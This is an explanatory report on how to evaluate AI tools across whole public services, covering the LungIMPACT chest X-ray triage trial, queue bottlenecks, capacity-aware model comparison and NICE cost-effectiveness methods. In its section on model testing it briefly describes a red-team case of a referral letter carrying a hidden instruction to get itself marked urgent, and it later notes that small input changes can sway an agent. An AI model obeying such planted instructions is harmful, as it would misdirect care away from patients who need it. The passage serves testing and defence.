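# Evaluating AI deployments whose effects spread through whole service systems

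## What does it mean for an AI tool's effects to spread through a service?

Hospitals, schools and benefits offices use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to read documents, rank cases, draft letters and flag risks. A developer can test such a tool by checking its answers. The people who run the service have more to evaluate, because changing one step of their work also changes the jobs of staff at the steps before and after it, the length of the queues that follow and sometimes, years later, the number of people who seek help. An AI tool's effects spread through a service when they occur beyond the place or time of its use. Health researchers studied such effects long before current AI tools existed, and much of the vocabulary for describing them comes from health care.

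### One referral sorter, four kinds of effect

Take a hospital department that receives letters from general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) asking it to see a patient. A nurse reads each letter, marks it urgent or routine and picks a clinic. The hospital then buys an AI tool that reads the letters first and proposes a priority and a clinic, which the nurse can accept or change. (The LungIMPACT trial tested a near relative, AI sorting of chest X-rays, in the National Health Service, the NHS.)

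*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides government AI into hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. A referral sorter, for example, might be a list of rules that a programmer wrote, such as "mark any letter that mentions a changing mole as urgent", or it might be a general-purpose language model. The difference matters a good deal if a patient wants to know why the hospital put her in the slow queue, but it matters less here because any of these designs could produce the effects below.

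The effect on the task is the change in how many minutes each letter takes to sort and how many letters end up in the right pile. For example, the nurse might now need one and a half minutes a letter instead of two. An evaluator can measure most of this effect by timing the nurse and checking the sorting against a sample of letters that a consultant has graded.

The nurse now checks the tool's suggestions instead of reading each letter from scratch, and she may give the hard letters more attention or stop reading the easy ones. If she overrules the tool and is wrong, she may have to explain herself in a way she never did before. A nurse who joins next year may never learn to sort letters unaided. *CIRCLE* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI in use, lists changes in workflow, decision-making authority and long-term skill among the consequences that evaluators should record. Effects on staff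 can also cancel gains on the task. *Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) points out that a correct output may still need so much checking that an apparent saving becomes extra work.

The tool can also affect the rest of the pathway, the sequence of steps that takes a patient from the GP's letter to treatment. If it sorts letters on the day they arrive, the urgent clinic fills sooner, and the scanner and laboratory that serve the clinic get busier. GPs change their behaviour too. They learn which phrases get a quick appointment and start to use them, and when a department answers promptly, they refer patients whom they would once have watched for another month. The tool can therefore lengthen the queue that the hospital bought it to shorten.

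The last effect falls on people who have no contact with the tool. Suppose the department sees 100 new patients a week, 30 urgent and 70 routine, and has 700 people in the routine queue. The tool marks a few more letters urgent than the nurse did, so the weekly split becomes 35 and 65. The last person in the routine queue would have waited ten weeks and now waits nearly eleven, although her letter arrived before the hospital had the tool. Evaluators call an effect on people or services that do not use the tool a spillover. A spillover can also be good, for example if the nurse spends her spare half-minutes ringing the patients who have waited longest. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (Bélisle-Pipon, Couture and colleagues, 2021) notes that AI can affect even people who are not ill or who rarely use the health service. It also describes how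 a local habit could become general. If doctors have routinely entered the best-paid billing codes, an algorithm that learns from their records will recommend those codes as normal practice.

Writers on AI evaluation often classify effects by order, but they define the orders differently. In *Reality Check* (2025), first-order effects concern the immediate output, such as whether it is accurate or toxic, and second-order effects are the long-term outcomes of use. Schwartz and Waters use "secondary" for near-term changes such as a new workflow. A "second-order" or "secondary" effect could therefore be a change in a nurse's morning routine or in the nursing profession, which is a reason to classify effects by where they occur.

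### Diffuse, system-level and delayed effects

A diffuse effect is a small change spread over many processes or people. The half-minute saved on each letter is an example. No nurse would notice it, but over 20,000 letters a month it adds up to 167 hours, roughly one full-time post. A system-level effect is a change in how a whole service works, such as its queues, capacity, staffing or demand. A delayed effect appears well after the change that caused it, possibly after people have stopped looking for it.

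People tend to confuse these properties because the effects that worry them most have all three. For example, nurses across the department slowly lose the habit of reading letters closely, and five years later the hospital cannot sort its referrals on a day when the software fails. But each property can occur without the others. The saved half-minutes are diffuse and immediate, and they do not change the service if they are absorbed into gaps in the working day. If a fault sends every letter to one clinic on a Monday, the effect is system-level by Tuesday, but it is concentrated in one place and not delayed. If the tool wrongly marks a letter about a cancer as routine, the harm may come two years later, to a single person, without changing the department's figures.

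Each property also makes the effect hard to measure. A diffuse effect is too small to see in any one case. A system-level effect will not show up in a comparison between patients of the same service, because they all share the same queue. A delayed effect may appear only after the study ends.

An intervention's effect is the difference between what happened and the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the intervention. If the routine wait falls from twelve weeks to ten after the hospital switches on the sorter, the sorter may not account for the full two weeks. The department may have hired a doctor in the same month, or waits may have fallen across the whole region. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators estimate it, often from similar services that do not have the tool. They then try to trace the effect along the causal chain, the sequence from policy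 and organisation through staff processes to outcomes for the people served. In the example, the chain runs from the hospital's rule about who may overrule the tool, through the nurse's checking, to a patient's treatment, and an improvement at one link can disappear at the next.

### Testing the model

Model-centred evaluation means testing an AI model's outputs against benchmarks, reference answers or red-team attacks, apart from the service that will use it. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and a red-team attack is a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave. For the sorter, a tester might take 2,000 old letters that consultants have already graded, count how often the model agrees with them, and then add a letter with a hidden instruction to mark it urgent. Schwartz and Waters trace the approach to developers, who need reproducible tests to improve a model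 and remove the setting to get them. The methods have since broadened. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) combines benchmarks, automated raters (software that grades a model's answers) and expert review to assess accuracy, safety and usefulness. Usefulness includes whether a person can understand an answer and act on it. This evaluation still judges answers and their readers, so it does not measure the length of a queue.

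Schwartz and Waters conclude that benchmarks yield little evidence on how staff take up a tool, work around it or ignore it. They compare most AI evaluation to a clinical trial that tests a compound under tight control, with no equivalent of epidemiology to track what happens afterwards. They have some stake in this conclusion because they are building FRAME, a forum that would run large trials of AI in realistic use for sponsors. They do not propose dropping benchmarks, which are worth keeping because they are quick and repeatable, and a hospital can have the results before the tool handles any referrals.

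### Judging a health technology

Health technology assessment (HTA) is the structured judgement of a health technology's benefits, harms, costs and wider consequences to inform a decision on its use. *The new definition of health technology assessment* (O'Rourke, Oortwijn and Schuller, 2020) presents an international definition in which "technology" includes programmes and systems as well as medicines and devices. It also includes interventions that organise care, so a tool that sorts referrals qualifies even though it does not treat patients. According to the notes to the definition, assessors should consider intended and unintended consequences in comparison with existing alternatives. The notes also mention effects on organisations, relatives and the wider population.

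Health technology assessment dates from 1976, when the US Office of Technology Assessment, an agency of Congress, published its first report on the subject. Technology assessment in general is a little older. Goodman (2025), in *Defining early health technology assessment*, recalls a 1976 definition of it that emphasized "unintended, indirect, or delayed" impacts, which nearly describes the referral sorter's awkward effects. Goodman argues that health assessors have since dropped much of this breadth, partly because the bodies that employ them have fixed mandates.

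Those bodies differ by country. Germany has the Institute for Quality and Efficiency in Health Care, France has the National Authority for Health and Canada has its Drug Agency, while hospitals and insurers sometimes do the work themselves. In England the main body is the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS and follows a set process from defining the question to issuing a recommendation. Its HealthTech programme covers diagnostics, devices and digital products, including AI, and bases its recommendations on clinical and cost effectiveness. NICE can recommend a promising product for early use on condition that further evidence follows within a fixed period. It also assesses products for routine use and products that the NHS already has. Under a new national access programme, a small number of technologies that NICE recommends will receive national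 NHS funding, much as medicines do.

Assessors need a common unit to compare a heart scan with a hearing test, and they usually use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by its health-related quality. In an example from POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, one year in full health and two years at half of full health each equal one QALY. The weights come from questionnaires. In the one NICE prefers, patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and a scale based on the general public's judgements converts their answers into a single number.

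Small gains in QALYs add up across many patients. Suppose faster sorting cuts a week from the wait of 10,000 people a year, each of whom lives at nine-tenths of full health until treatment. Each gains about 0.002 of a QALY, or some 17 hours of full health, and together they gain about 19.2 QALYs. Whether that justifies the price depends on the cost-effectiveness threshold, the most a health system will normally pay for one additional QALY. At £20,000 per QALY, the gain would justify spending about £385,000 a year. In 2026 NICE raised its standard range from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000, but only for technology appraisals, which cover new medicines and some other technologies. It has not extended the increase to the rest of its HealthTech guidance.

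The threshold is meant to account for a spillover onto other patients. Money that the NHS spends on a sorter cannot be spent on their care, and in principle the threshold marks the point at which they lose more health than the sorter's patients gain. The old range did not come from measurements of that loss, so it is a rougher guide than its round figures make it seem.

Some benefits appear too late to be measured before a decision is made. In December 2026 NICE recommended CaRi-Heart, an AI tool that identifies a raised risk of heart attack up to ten years ahead, as ICT&health reported in *NHS to deploy AI for earlier detection of heart attack risk* (2026). Assessors deciding in 2026 cannot count the heart attacks of 2036, so they may turn to a surrogate outcome, an early measure used in place of the later outcome that matters. NICE's *International collaboration provides new guidance on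 the use of surrogate endpoints* gives the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure, where the fall in pressure is used to predict fewer strokes and heart attacks. For the sorter, the obvious surrogate is the number of days between the letter and the first appointment. A shorter wait is a reasonable stand-in for better health when the letter concerns a suspected skin cancer but a poor one when it concerns a harmless cyst, so the average wait could fall without anybody becoming healthier.

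### Studying interventions with many moving parts

A complex intervention is one whose effect depends on several interacting parts, on the people who deliver it and on the setting. The UK's Medical Research Council published guidance in 2000 because researchers were struggling to develop such interventions and measure their impact (Datta and Petticrew, 2013, *Challenges to evaluating complex interventions*). In the original guidance, the complexity came from the components, which act both separately and on one another, at the level of the patient, the service or the whole population. *A new framework for developing and evaluating complex interventions* (Skivington, Matthews and colleagues, 2021), the current version, gives as much weight to the setting. One of its examples is a scheme in Glasgow that linked patients to community resources. The scheme took different forms in different GP surgeries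 and dealt with anything from bereavement to substance use, which made it hard to choose what to measure.

Skivington and colleagues suggest that researchers treat interventions as "events in systems", because the people in a system respond to what happens to them. After a ban on multi-buy discounts for alcohol, retailers cut the price of single products to match the old offers. GPs adapt in the same way when they learn which phrases work best on the sorter. The sorter's software may be simple on its own, but together with the nurse, the clinic and the GPs it is a complex intervention.

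Researchers in this tradition start from a programme theory, an explicit account of how an intervention is expected to produce its effects and under what conditions. For the sorter, the theory might be that the tool marks urgent letters on the day they arrive, the nurse trusts it enough to act, and the urgent clinic has free appointments, so patients with serious disease start treatment sooner. Writing out these steps shows where the theory is weak, because if the clinic has no free appointments, better sorting only changes the order in which people wait.

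Skivington and colleagues describe a trade-off between precise answers to narrow questions and less certain answers to broad ones, and they advise researchers to choose the questions most useful to decision makers. Datta and Petticrew suspect that some researchers call their interventions complex to strengthen a funding proposal. When researchers evaluate a complex intervention properly, the results can inform an HTA, since the 2021 framework makes costs and resources one of its core elements.

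HTA and research on complex interventions thus both try to account for the queues, costs, habits and bystanders that model-centred evaluation leaves out. Model-centred evaluation has the advantage of timing, because a hospital, school or benefits office has to decide on an AI tool before seeing it work in its own service. The health economist Martin Buxton described the difficulty with early assessment in a 1987 line that Goodman quotes: "It's always too early until, unfortunately, it's suddenly too late!" The question is whether HTA and research on complex interventions can supply the missing evidence in time for the decision.

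## Why can an accurate model leave a service no better off?

LungIMPACT was a randomised trial of AI sorting for chest X-rays in five NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals in England. On days when the software moved the worrying X-rays to the front of the reading queue, staff reported them sooner, but patients did not get a CT scan or a lung cancer diagnosis any sooner.

The trial tested a short programme theory. Its entry in the ISRCTN clinical study register, *Does triage of chest X-rays with artificial intelligence shorten the time* (2023), says one promising way to speed up diagnosis is to give patients their results sooner and move on to the next step. For a patient with a suspicious X-ray, that step is usually a CT scan, which shows the chest in far more detail.

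### Faster reports, the same wait for a scan

Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*, describe a trial designed to separate the effect of reordering from everything else the software does. The software, Qure.ai's qXR, read every X-ray in the trial, all of them requested by GPs. The team randomly assigned each weekday at each site to be prioritised or not. On prioritised days, the software notified the reading list when it suspected an abnormality, so that staff could report that X-ray immediately. On the other days it sent no notice, but whoever reported the X-ray could still see the software's marks on the image.

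The analysis covered 93,326 X-rays taken between July 2023 and December 2024, and doctors diagnosed lung cancer in 558 of the patients.

| Median time from X-ray to | Prioritised days | Other days | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | 34.1 hours | 47.0 hours | 0.85 (0.83–0.87) |
| CT scan, all scans | 53 days | 53 days | 0.97 (0.93–1.02) |
| CT scan, scans within 14 days only | 8 days | 8 days | 1.00 (0.91–1.10) |
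| Urgent cancer referral | 14 days | 15 days | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |
| Lung cancer diagnosis | 44 days | 46 days | 0.98 (0.83–1.16) |
| Start of treatment | 76 days | 72.5 days | 1.00 (0.84–1.19) |

The ratio divides the typical time on prioritised days by the typical time on other days, so a figure below 1 means prioritised days were faster. It uses geometric means, which are less sensitive to a few very long waits than ordinary averages. Only the interval for reports lies entirely below 1. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis did not differ significantly either.

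The intervals also show how large an effect the trial could have missed. For diagnosis, the data are compatible with a reduction of up to 17%, or about eight days out of 46, which a patient might well care about. The interval for CT is narrower, but the data include many scans done months later for unrelated reasons, which is why the median wait for a scan is longer than the median wait for a diagnosis. Only 2,766 of the 13,347 scans took place within 14 days of the X-ray, and among these the interval rules out a saving of much more than half a day.

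England's recommended pathway for lung cancer includes a CT on the same day as a suspicious X-ray if possible, and within 72 hours at most. On prioritised days, 88 patients had a same-day scan and 241 had one within 72 hours, compared with 84 and 236 on other days.

Woznitza and colleagues think the reports, though faster, were still too slow to change what happened next, perhaps because the trusts had little capacity to report immediately or to arrange follow-up tests. Poor accuracy is an unlikely explanation, because the software marked something abnormal on the X-rays of 503 of the 558 people with cancer (90%).

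Their main reason for thinking so is an earlier trial, radioX, by some of the same researchers. *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022) reports the trial, which used no AI and randomised half-day sessions at one London hospital. In some sessions a radiographer reported each X-ray before the patient left the department, and the hospital offered a same-day CT to anyone whose X-ray looked suspicious. In the others a radiographer reported within 24 hours. The median time to a report was only about an hour shorter with immediate reporting, but the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 32 days, compared with 63 days without it. In LungIMPACT, reports came 13 hours sooner but diagnoses came no earlier. The likely reason for the difference is that patients with immediate reports in radioX were still in the building when the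 hospital could offer them a scan. The radioX result is less secure, since it rests on 49 cancers at a single hospital (P = 0.03), although a neighbouring hospital with ordinary reporting also had a median of 63 days.

One could call LungIMPACT an unfair test of the software because it gave staff faster reports but no new way to act on them. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *AI-driven prioritisation of abnormal chest X-rays* acknowledges that the trial left the usual care pathway unchanged. Woznitza and colleagues reply that if they had required immediate review of every flagged X-ray, any improvement might have come from that requirement rather than the AI. They point to a small Scottish evaluation in which the average time to treatment fell from 58 days to 51 after a hospital introduced chest X-ray software. The hospital had also added a radiologist, administrative support and a member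 of staff to guide patients along the pathway, so nobody can say how much the software contributed.

### Bottlenecks

A bottleneck is the step in a process that has the least capacity for the work reaching it. Suppose a CT scanner has ten open appointments a day and 150 people are waiting, so a new patient waits 15 days. The hospital then starts reporting every X-ray half a day sooner. Patients join the CT queue half a day earlier, but they join in the same order and the scanner still takes ten a day, so each patient waits half a day longer in that queue and is scanned at the same time as before. The example is close to conditions in England, where the median wait in April 2025 was two days for the report on a chest X-ray requested by a GP and 15 days for a chest CT.

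*Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) reports 34 interviews with staff at the five hospitals in the LungIMPACT trial, which suggest that the software could fail to help for opposite reasons. One site had 13 radiographers who could report X-rays and already offered same-day CT, so the software had little delay to remove. At another, a radiologist said there were no spare scanner appointments, so scanning one patient sooner meant putting off another. Patients in the same study described an earlier delay, when their GPs had not sent them for an X-ray. The trial found no significant benefit at any of the five sites.

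A tool that reorders cases can help a good deal if the step it reorders is the bottleneck, because waits grow steeply as that step nears full capacity. For a single reader, with cases arriving at random and taking a random time to read, the average wait equals the average reading time multiplied by *u*/(1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the time that the reader is busy. If the reader is busy 64% of the time, the average wait is about 1.8 reading times. At 95% it is 19 reading times, so moving a case to the front of the queue can save it a lot of waiting.

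Thompson, Fergus and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time*, compared reporting times before and after an academic hospital in Chicago installed a device that flags CT scans showing a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. During working hours, the average time to report a scan that showed a clot fell by 22.2 minutes, from 68.9 to 46.7 (95% interval 5.9 to 38.6). At night and on weekends it fell by 2.8 minutes, with an interval from an 11-minute increase to a 17-minute decrease. The device was the same at all hours, but the workload differed. A new scan of some kind arrived every 2.2 minutes in working hours and every 3.2 minutes at other times, and each took a little over six minutes to read on average. With three radiologists on duty, those figures imply that each was busy about 95% of the time in working hours and 64% outside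 them.

Thompson and colleagues, most of whom work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had built a queueing model that predicted savings of 29.6 and 2.1 minutes, close to what they observed. The same model implies that a fourth radiologist in working hours would have cut the device's benefit almost to zero, while losing one of the three at night could have raised it to nearly an hour. This sensitivity also makes the match weaker evidence for the model, because the hospital typically had three or four radiologists on site and the prediction for working hours matches only if there were three. The team also had to discard 5,327 of 16,579 scans because the records showed reports completed before the scans had ended.

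*Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023) shows mathematically that sorting a queue into urgent and non-urgent helps most where a service is busy and short of staff. The proof applies beyond radiology to any algorithm that sorts customers in this way, such as one that moves some benefit claims ahead of others. Sorting does not add capacity, however. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models several devices working on one queue of brain scans. Patients with the conditions the devices look for waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. The model has a single radiologist reading all the scans, which makes both effects larger than they would be with more radiologists.

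### Alerts and limited places

Many public-service tools pick out people who might need help and prompt them, or a member of staff, to act, without reordering a queue. A university might flag students at risk of dropping out so that an adviser can contact them. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) models what happens when such alerts direct people to a service with a fixed number of places. In the model, some people the tool flags never ask for the service, and some it doesn't flag ask anyway.

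In their example, each of 100 people has a 10% chance of requesting the service, or 60% if the tool flags them. Each person also has a value, spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the group, that can be read as the probability that they need the service. The tool ranks everyone perfectly by this value. If there are more requests than places, the service picks among the requests at random, much as a first-come, first-served booking line does.

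Suppose the tool flags the top 40 of 100 people. Those 40 have an average value of 0.8, and 24 of them make a request, for a combined value of 19.2. The other 60 have an average value of 0.3, and six of them make a request, which adds 1.8. The service therefore receives 30 requests with a combined value of 21. If it has 40 places, ten stay empty. Flagging the top 60 instead produces 40 requests with a combined value of 26.

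| Places | Flagged | Expected requests | Served | Expected value served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Top 40% | 30 | 30 | 21 |
| 40 | Top 60% | 40 | 40 | 26 |
| 10 | Top 40% | 30 | 10 | 7.0 |
| 10 | Top 30% | 25 | 10 | 7.1 |

With ten places the problem is the reverse, because every additional request competes with the others, which Chan and colleagues call cannibalisation. The best choice is to flag about the top 30%. Flagging one more person raises the average value of the requests only if that person's value is above the current average, and at 30% both are roughly 0.7. Flagging fewer people is no better, because requests from people the tool did not flag would then take up more of the places. The general rule is to work out how many people the service must flag to fill its places and how many it should flag to maximise the average value of the requests, and then to use the larger number.

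The gain from choosing the right cut-off varies widely here. Flagging 40% when 60% would be best loses about a fifth of the achievable value, but with ten places, flagging 40% loses almost nothing. The loss can be larger in other populations. Chan and colleagues found that fixed cut-offs lost up to half of the value in a simulation where most people had little need and a minority had a lot.

A service that is very short of places may gain more by changing how it allocates them. If the ten-place service could flag everyone and then serve the requests with the highest scores, the value served would be about 9.2 instead of 7.1. Services often do not do this for several reasons, according to Chan and colleagues, including that booking systems may be unable to use the scores and staff may consider it unfair to let an algorithm decide who goes first.

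### Choosing between two models

The ranking in that example was perfect, so accuracy did not cause the differences. When the available models are imperfect, a buyer usually compares them by their AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who will develop a disease than to a randomly chosen patient who will not. Random scoring has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking has an AUC of 1. The curve plots the share of true cases that the model catches against the share of healthy people it flags by mistake, for every possible cut-off, and the area under it gives all the cut-offs equal weight.

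A service uses only a few of a model's possible cut-offs. If a ward can follow up only 20 patients in a shift, it does not matter how well the model separates patients in the middle of the ranking. Chan and colleagues therefore propose an Operational AUC, which takes the value served at the model's best cut-off for each level of capacity the service expects, then averages across those levels. The calculation needs three things that a standard accuracy test does not supply: how often people request the service without an alert, how much an alert changes that, and how many places there are.

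The researchers tested the measure on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using records of 85,160 stays in eight New York hospitals. They compared a commercial score from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, with a model they had trained themselves. Epic's score had an AUC of 0.826 and their own model 0.806. In the simulation, a physician assistant covers 200 patients in a shift and can check between 10 and 100 of them. When the assistant could check only 10 to 30, the researchers' model improved timely treatment of patients with sepsis by 13.1% on average and by up to 22.8% compared with Epic's score, despite its lower AUC. The two models' curves cross, and the researchers' model caught more of the true cases when the hospital flagged only a small share of patients. The Operational AUC correctly ranked the researchers' model higher, at 0.39 against 0.34.

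The advantage did not appear at higher capacity, so a well-staffed hospital could reasonably have chosen a model by AUC. The cut-off mattered more than the choice of model, since commonly used fixed cut-offs lost up to 40% of the value that the best cut-off achieved. All of these figures come from a simulation, and no patient's treatment changed because of the study. The researchers estimated the 10% and 60% response rates with a clinician at the hospitals.

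### What benchmarks for public agencies leave out

Hospitals can consult trials, but a benefits office that wants an AI agent, a system that carries out several steps of a task with little supervision, will mostly find benchmarks. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 1,300 papers on benchmarks for such agents in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*. Drawing on research in public administration, they looked for benchmarks that link tasks as an office does, so that a mistake in one affects the next. They also looked for realistic tasks, work that public bodies do, and results that include cost and fairness as well as the success rate.

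No benchmark met all the criteria. About 21% of the papers reported what the agent cost to run, and 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, such as whether the agent performs equally well for different groups. Only one paper reported both. Eight benchmarks combined linked tasks with public-sector work, covering subjects such as court administration, climate finance and logistics.

Rystrøm and colleagues used a language model to classify the papers, after comparing its labels with their own on a sample of 54. Agreement was good for cost and fairness but poor on whether a benchmark links its tasks together, a label the model applied about three times as often as they did. The model also counted fewer benchmarks as relevant to the public sector than they did, so the true number may be higher than eight. The finding that none meets all the criteria is more reliable, because only one paper could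 have met the requirement on cost and fairness.

The demand for linked tasks comes from past failures. Rystrøm and colleagues cite research concluding that the designers of two automated systems, a Dutch benefits system and Michigan's MIDAS, concentrated on the decision and neglected the steps before and after it. But a benchmark that met every criterion would still end when the agent finished its work. It would not include a limited number of caseworkers or a claimant who ignores the letter, which determine the result in Chan and colleagues' model.

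### What only a test of the model can supply

None of this makes tests of the model dispensable, and LungIMPACT itself illustrates why. Its main results say nothing about the kinds of mistake the software makes. To find out, the team had to compare the software's findings with the radiology reports, which disagreed on 28,261 X-rays, and then ask experienced readers to look again at 26,505 of them. The readers found something that needed action in 4,994, or 19%. (The paper's abstract gives 6,750, a total that also includes the 1,756 X-rays that nobody reviewed.)

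The software's errors differed greatly by type of finding. For opacities, pale patches that can have many causes, it raised 7,931 correct alarms and 11,284 false ones. For cavities, hollow spaces in the lung, it raised few false alarms but missed 35 of 75. These figures come only from X-rays on which the software and the report disagreed about something, so its record on all X-rays is presumably better. A department could use them to decide which of the software's marks deserve a second look, which it could not learn from how long patients waited for a scan.

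Error types also matter because software that misses the same things as the radiologist is of little use as a second reader. *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a way to check this, in which each patient has an AI reading, an emergency physician's reading and a CT scan within four hours to show which reading was right. In the LungIMPACT trial, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the human report called it normal in 53 of the 558 people with cancer. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, against 38 days when both found something. In 22 other people, only the human report called the X-ray abnormal. The longer wait in the first group is the best sign in the trial that the software might speed up some diagnoses, though by catching cancers and not by sorting the queue. It is weak evidence, because the team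 had not planned the analysis in advance, the software may have marked something unrelated to the cancer, and the readers had seen its marks and overruled them.

Observing the service is also not enough to assess the risk of deliberate attacks, because a trial in which nobody tries to cheat the system doesn't show how easy it is to cheat. Rystrøm and colleagues warn that if small changes to an input can alter an agent's decision, people who know the trick gain an advantage over those who do not. Testers can look for such tricks before anyone has a reason to use them. The reviewers left this kind of robustness out of their criteria because the papers defined it in too many different ways to compare.

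Accuracy for small groups is also hard to measure in a trial. A group that makes up 5% of patients would have supplied about 28 of LungIMPACT's 558 cancers, or 14 for each arrangement, which is far too few to detect a difference. Outside a trial, testers can collect as many examples from that group as they need. One benchmark in Rystrøm and colleagues' review, for example, compares how agents perform in 11 languages.

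However, test results can mislead if the sample differs from the patients the tool will be used on. *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system* examined patients at four hospitals in Turkey and Bulgaria who had had both an X-ray and a CT scan. Doctors order a CT when they already suspect something, so abnormalities were probably more common in this sample than among ordinary patients, a limitation noted in the study. Suppose a tool catches 90% of the people with a disease and correctly clears 90% of those without it. If 30% of the people tested have the disease, 79% of the tool's alarms are correct. If 0.6% have it, which was the rate of lung cancer in LungIMPACT, about 5% of the alarms are correct.

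False alarms also take up places at the front of a queue, so error rates from a model test can help predict waits. In Thompson and colleagues' queueing model, a device saves no time if it flags no scans or all of them. The researchers took the device's error rates from the manufacturer's submission to the FDA and the arrival and reading times from the hospital's records. They had to ask the department how many radiologists were on duty because the records did not show it.

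## How does health technology assessment judge a tool, and where does AI strain it?

In September 2023, while the LungIMPACT trial of qXR was still running, NICE had to advise the NHS on the same kind of software. Its guidance, *Artificial intelligence-derived software to analyse chest X-rays for suspected lung cancer* (2023), covers 14 products, including qXR. NICE produced it through an early value assessment, a quicker form of HTA for promising products with little evidence. The committee followed the steps of an ordinary assessment as far as it could, but stopped before comparing the software's cost with its possible health benefits.

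### Scope and evidence

An assessment starts with a scope, which sets the population, the intervention, the comparator and the outcomes. NICE published the scope for the X-ray software, *Artificial Intelligence software for analysing chest X-ray images* (2022), ten months before the guidance. The population was adults whom GPs had sent for a chest X-ray. The intervention was a radiologist or reporting radiographer working with the software, and the comparator was one working without it. The outcomes were accuracy, reading times, waits for a CT scan and a diagnosis, and costs.

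Assessors then search for every study that fits the scope, check its quality and combine the results where they can. NICE gives this work to an outside group, which in this case found no published study of the software in patients referred by GPs. The group then widened its search and included six studies that compared specialists with and without the software, in patients whose route to the X-ray was unclear, and later five that compared the software alone with a specialist alone. Only one of the 11 clearly involved GP patients, and it tested the software alone. The NHS could not use the software that way because none of the products had approval for autonomous diagnosis. The group found no evidence for ten of the 14 products, including qXR.

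The mismatch in patients mattered to the committee because GPs mostly request chest X-rays to rule cancer out. Hospital patients are more likely to be ill, and their disease may be advanced enough to be easy to see. All 11 studies also looked back at existing X-rays, and some excluded poor images or very small nodules.

Two studies, both of the product Red dot, reported accuracy for lung cancer itself. One found that sensitivity, the share of people with cancer whom the test detects, was significantly higher with the software. Specificity, the share of people without cancer whom the test correctly clears, was lower, but not significantly. Two other studies timed the readers, and neither found them faster with the software. No study measured the time to a CT referral or a diagnosis.

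### From evidence to a ratio

The next step is a decision model, a calculation that follows a group of patients along each route they might take, with and without the product. Each route has a probability, a cost and a health result. One route for the X-ray software runs from a suspicious image to a CT scan and early treatment, and another from a missed tumour to a late diagnosis. The outside group sketched such a model. The committee thought this was a good basic framework but asked what would happen to people whose cancer did not show on the X-ray and who might later turn up in an emergency department. Since no study had followed patients from the software's reading to their long-term health, the committee was willing to accept a linked-evidence approach, in which modellers take accuracy and time to diagnosis from some studies and long-term outcomes from others.

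The group had too little data to run its model, so this example uses invented figures. Suppose GPs send 10,000 people for a chest X-ray and 60 of them have lung cancer, about the rate in LungIMPACT. Readers spot 48 of the cancers without the software and 51 with it. The three extra patients start treatment earlier, at an added cost of £10,000 each, and gain two QALYs each. The software costs £80,000, and its false alarms lead to CT scans for 200 people without cancer, at £110 each.

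| | Without software | With software | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers spotted on the X-ray | 48 | 51 | 3 |
| Cost of care for the 10,000 people | £2,000,000 | £2,132,000 | £132,000 |
| QALYs for the 10,000 people | 80,000 | 80,006 | 6 |

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost divided by the extra health:

ICER = (C1 − C0) / (E1 − E0) = £132,000 / 6 = £22,000 per QALY

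C1 and E1 are the cost and health effect with the new product, and C0 and E0 are the same quantities for the comparator.

Assessors compare this figure with the cost-effectiveness threshold. According to DIA Global Forum's *NICE Methods Changes* (2026), committees using the old range expected a medicine's ICER to be below £20,000, weighed factors such as uncertainty and innovation if it was between £20,000 and £30,000, and did not consider the medicine cost effective above that. The new range of £25,000 to £35,000 covers only technology appraisals, though NICE has proposed extending it to its other guidance. Until the government decides, the route a product takes through NICE can affect its chances. At £22,000 per QALY, the invented software is below the new range in a technology appraisal but within the old range in other HealthTech guidance. Some devices used to face a stricter rule than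 either range. According to NICE's *Accelerating innovation*, medical devices will no longer have to save the NHS money to be recommended.

The ratio has an awkward property. If a different product saved £132,000 and lost patients six QALYs, its ICER would also be £22,000. Assessors therefore often use the net-benefit form, which converts health into money at the threshold, written λ:

Net benefit = λ × (E1 − E0) − (C1 − C0)

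A positive net benefit means the product is worth its cost. At a threshold of £25,000, the X-ray software has a net benefit of £150,000 − £132,000 = £18,000, while the product that saves money and harms patients has a net benefit of −£18,000. At £20,000, the X-ray software's net benefit falls to −£12,000.

The ratio is unstable when few patients benefit. The software adds six QALYs to a total of 80,000, and all six come from three people. If readers spot two extra cancers instead of three, the gain falls to four QALYs, the extra cost is £122,000 and the ICER rises to £30,500. A different result for one patient in 10,000 is therefore enough to move the product from below the new range to well inside it.

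Assessors handle this uncertainty by running the model many times with different plausible inputs. Suppose the software might lead readers to zero, three or six extra cancers, each equally likely. At £25,000 per QALY, the net benefits are −£102,000, £18,000 and £138,000. The average is still £18,000, but the committee can now see a one-in-three chance that the NHS would spend £102,000 for no health gain. The ratio can't be used here because it is undefined when the health gain is zero. A further step, value-of-information analysis, estimates how much it would be worth paying to reduce the uncertainty before deciding.

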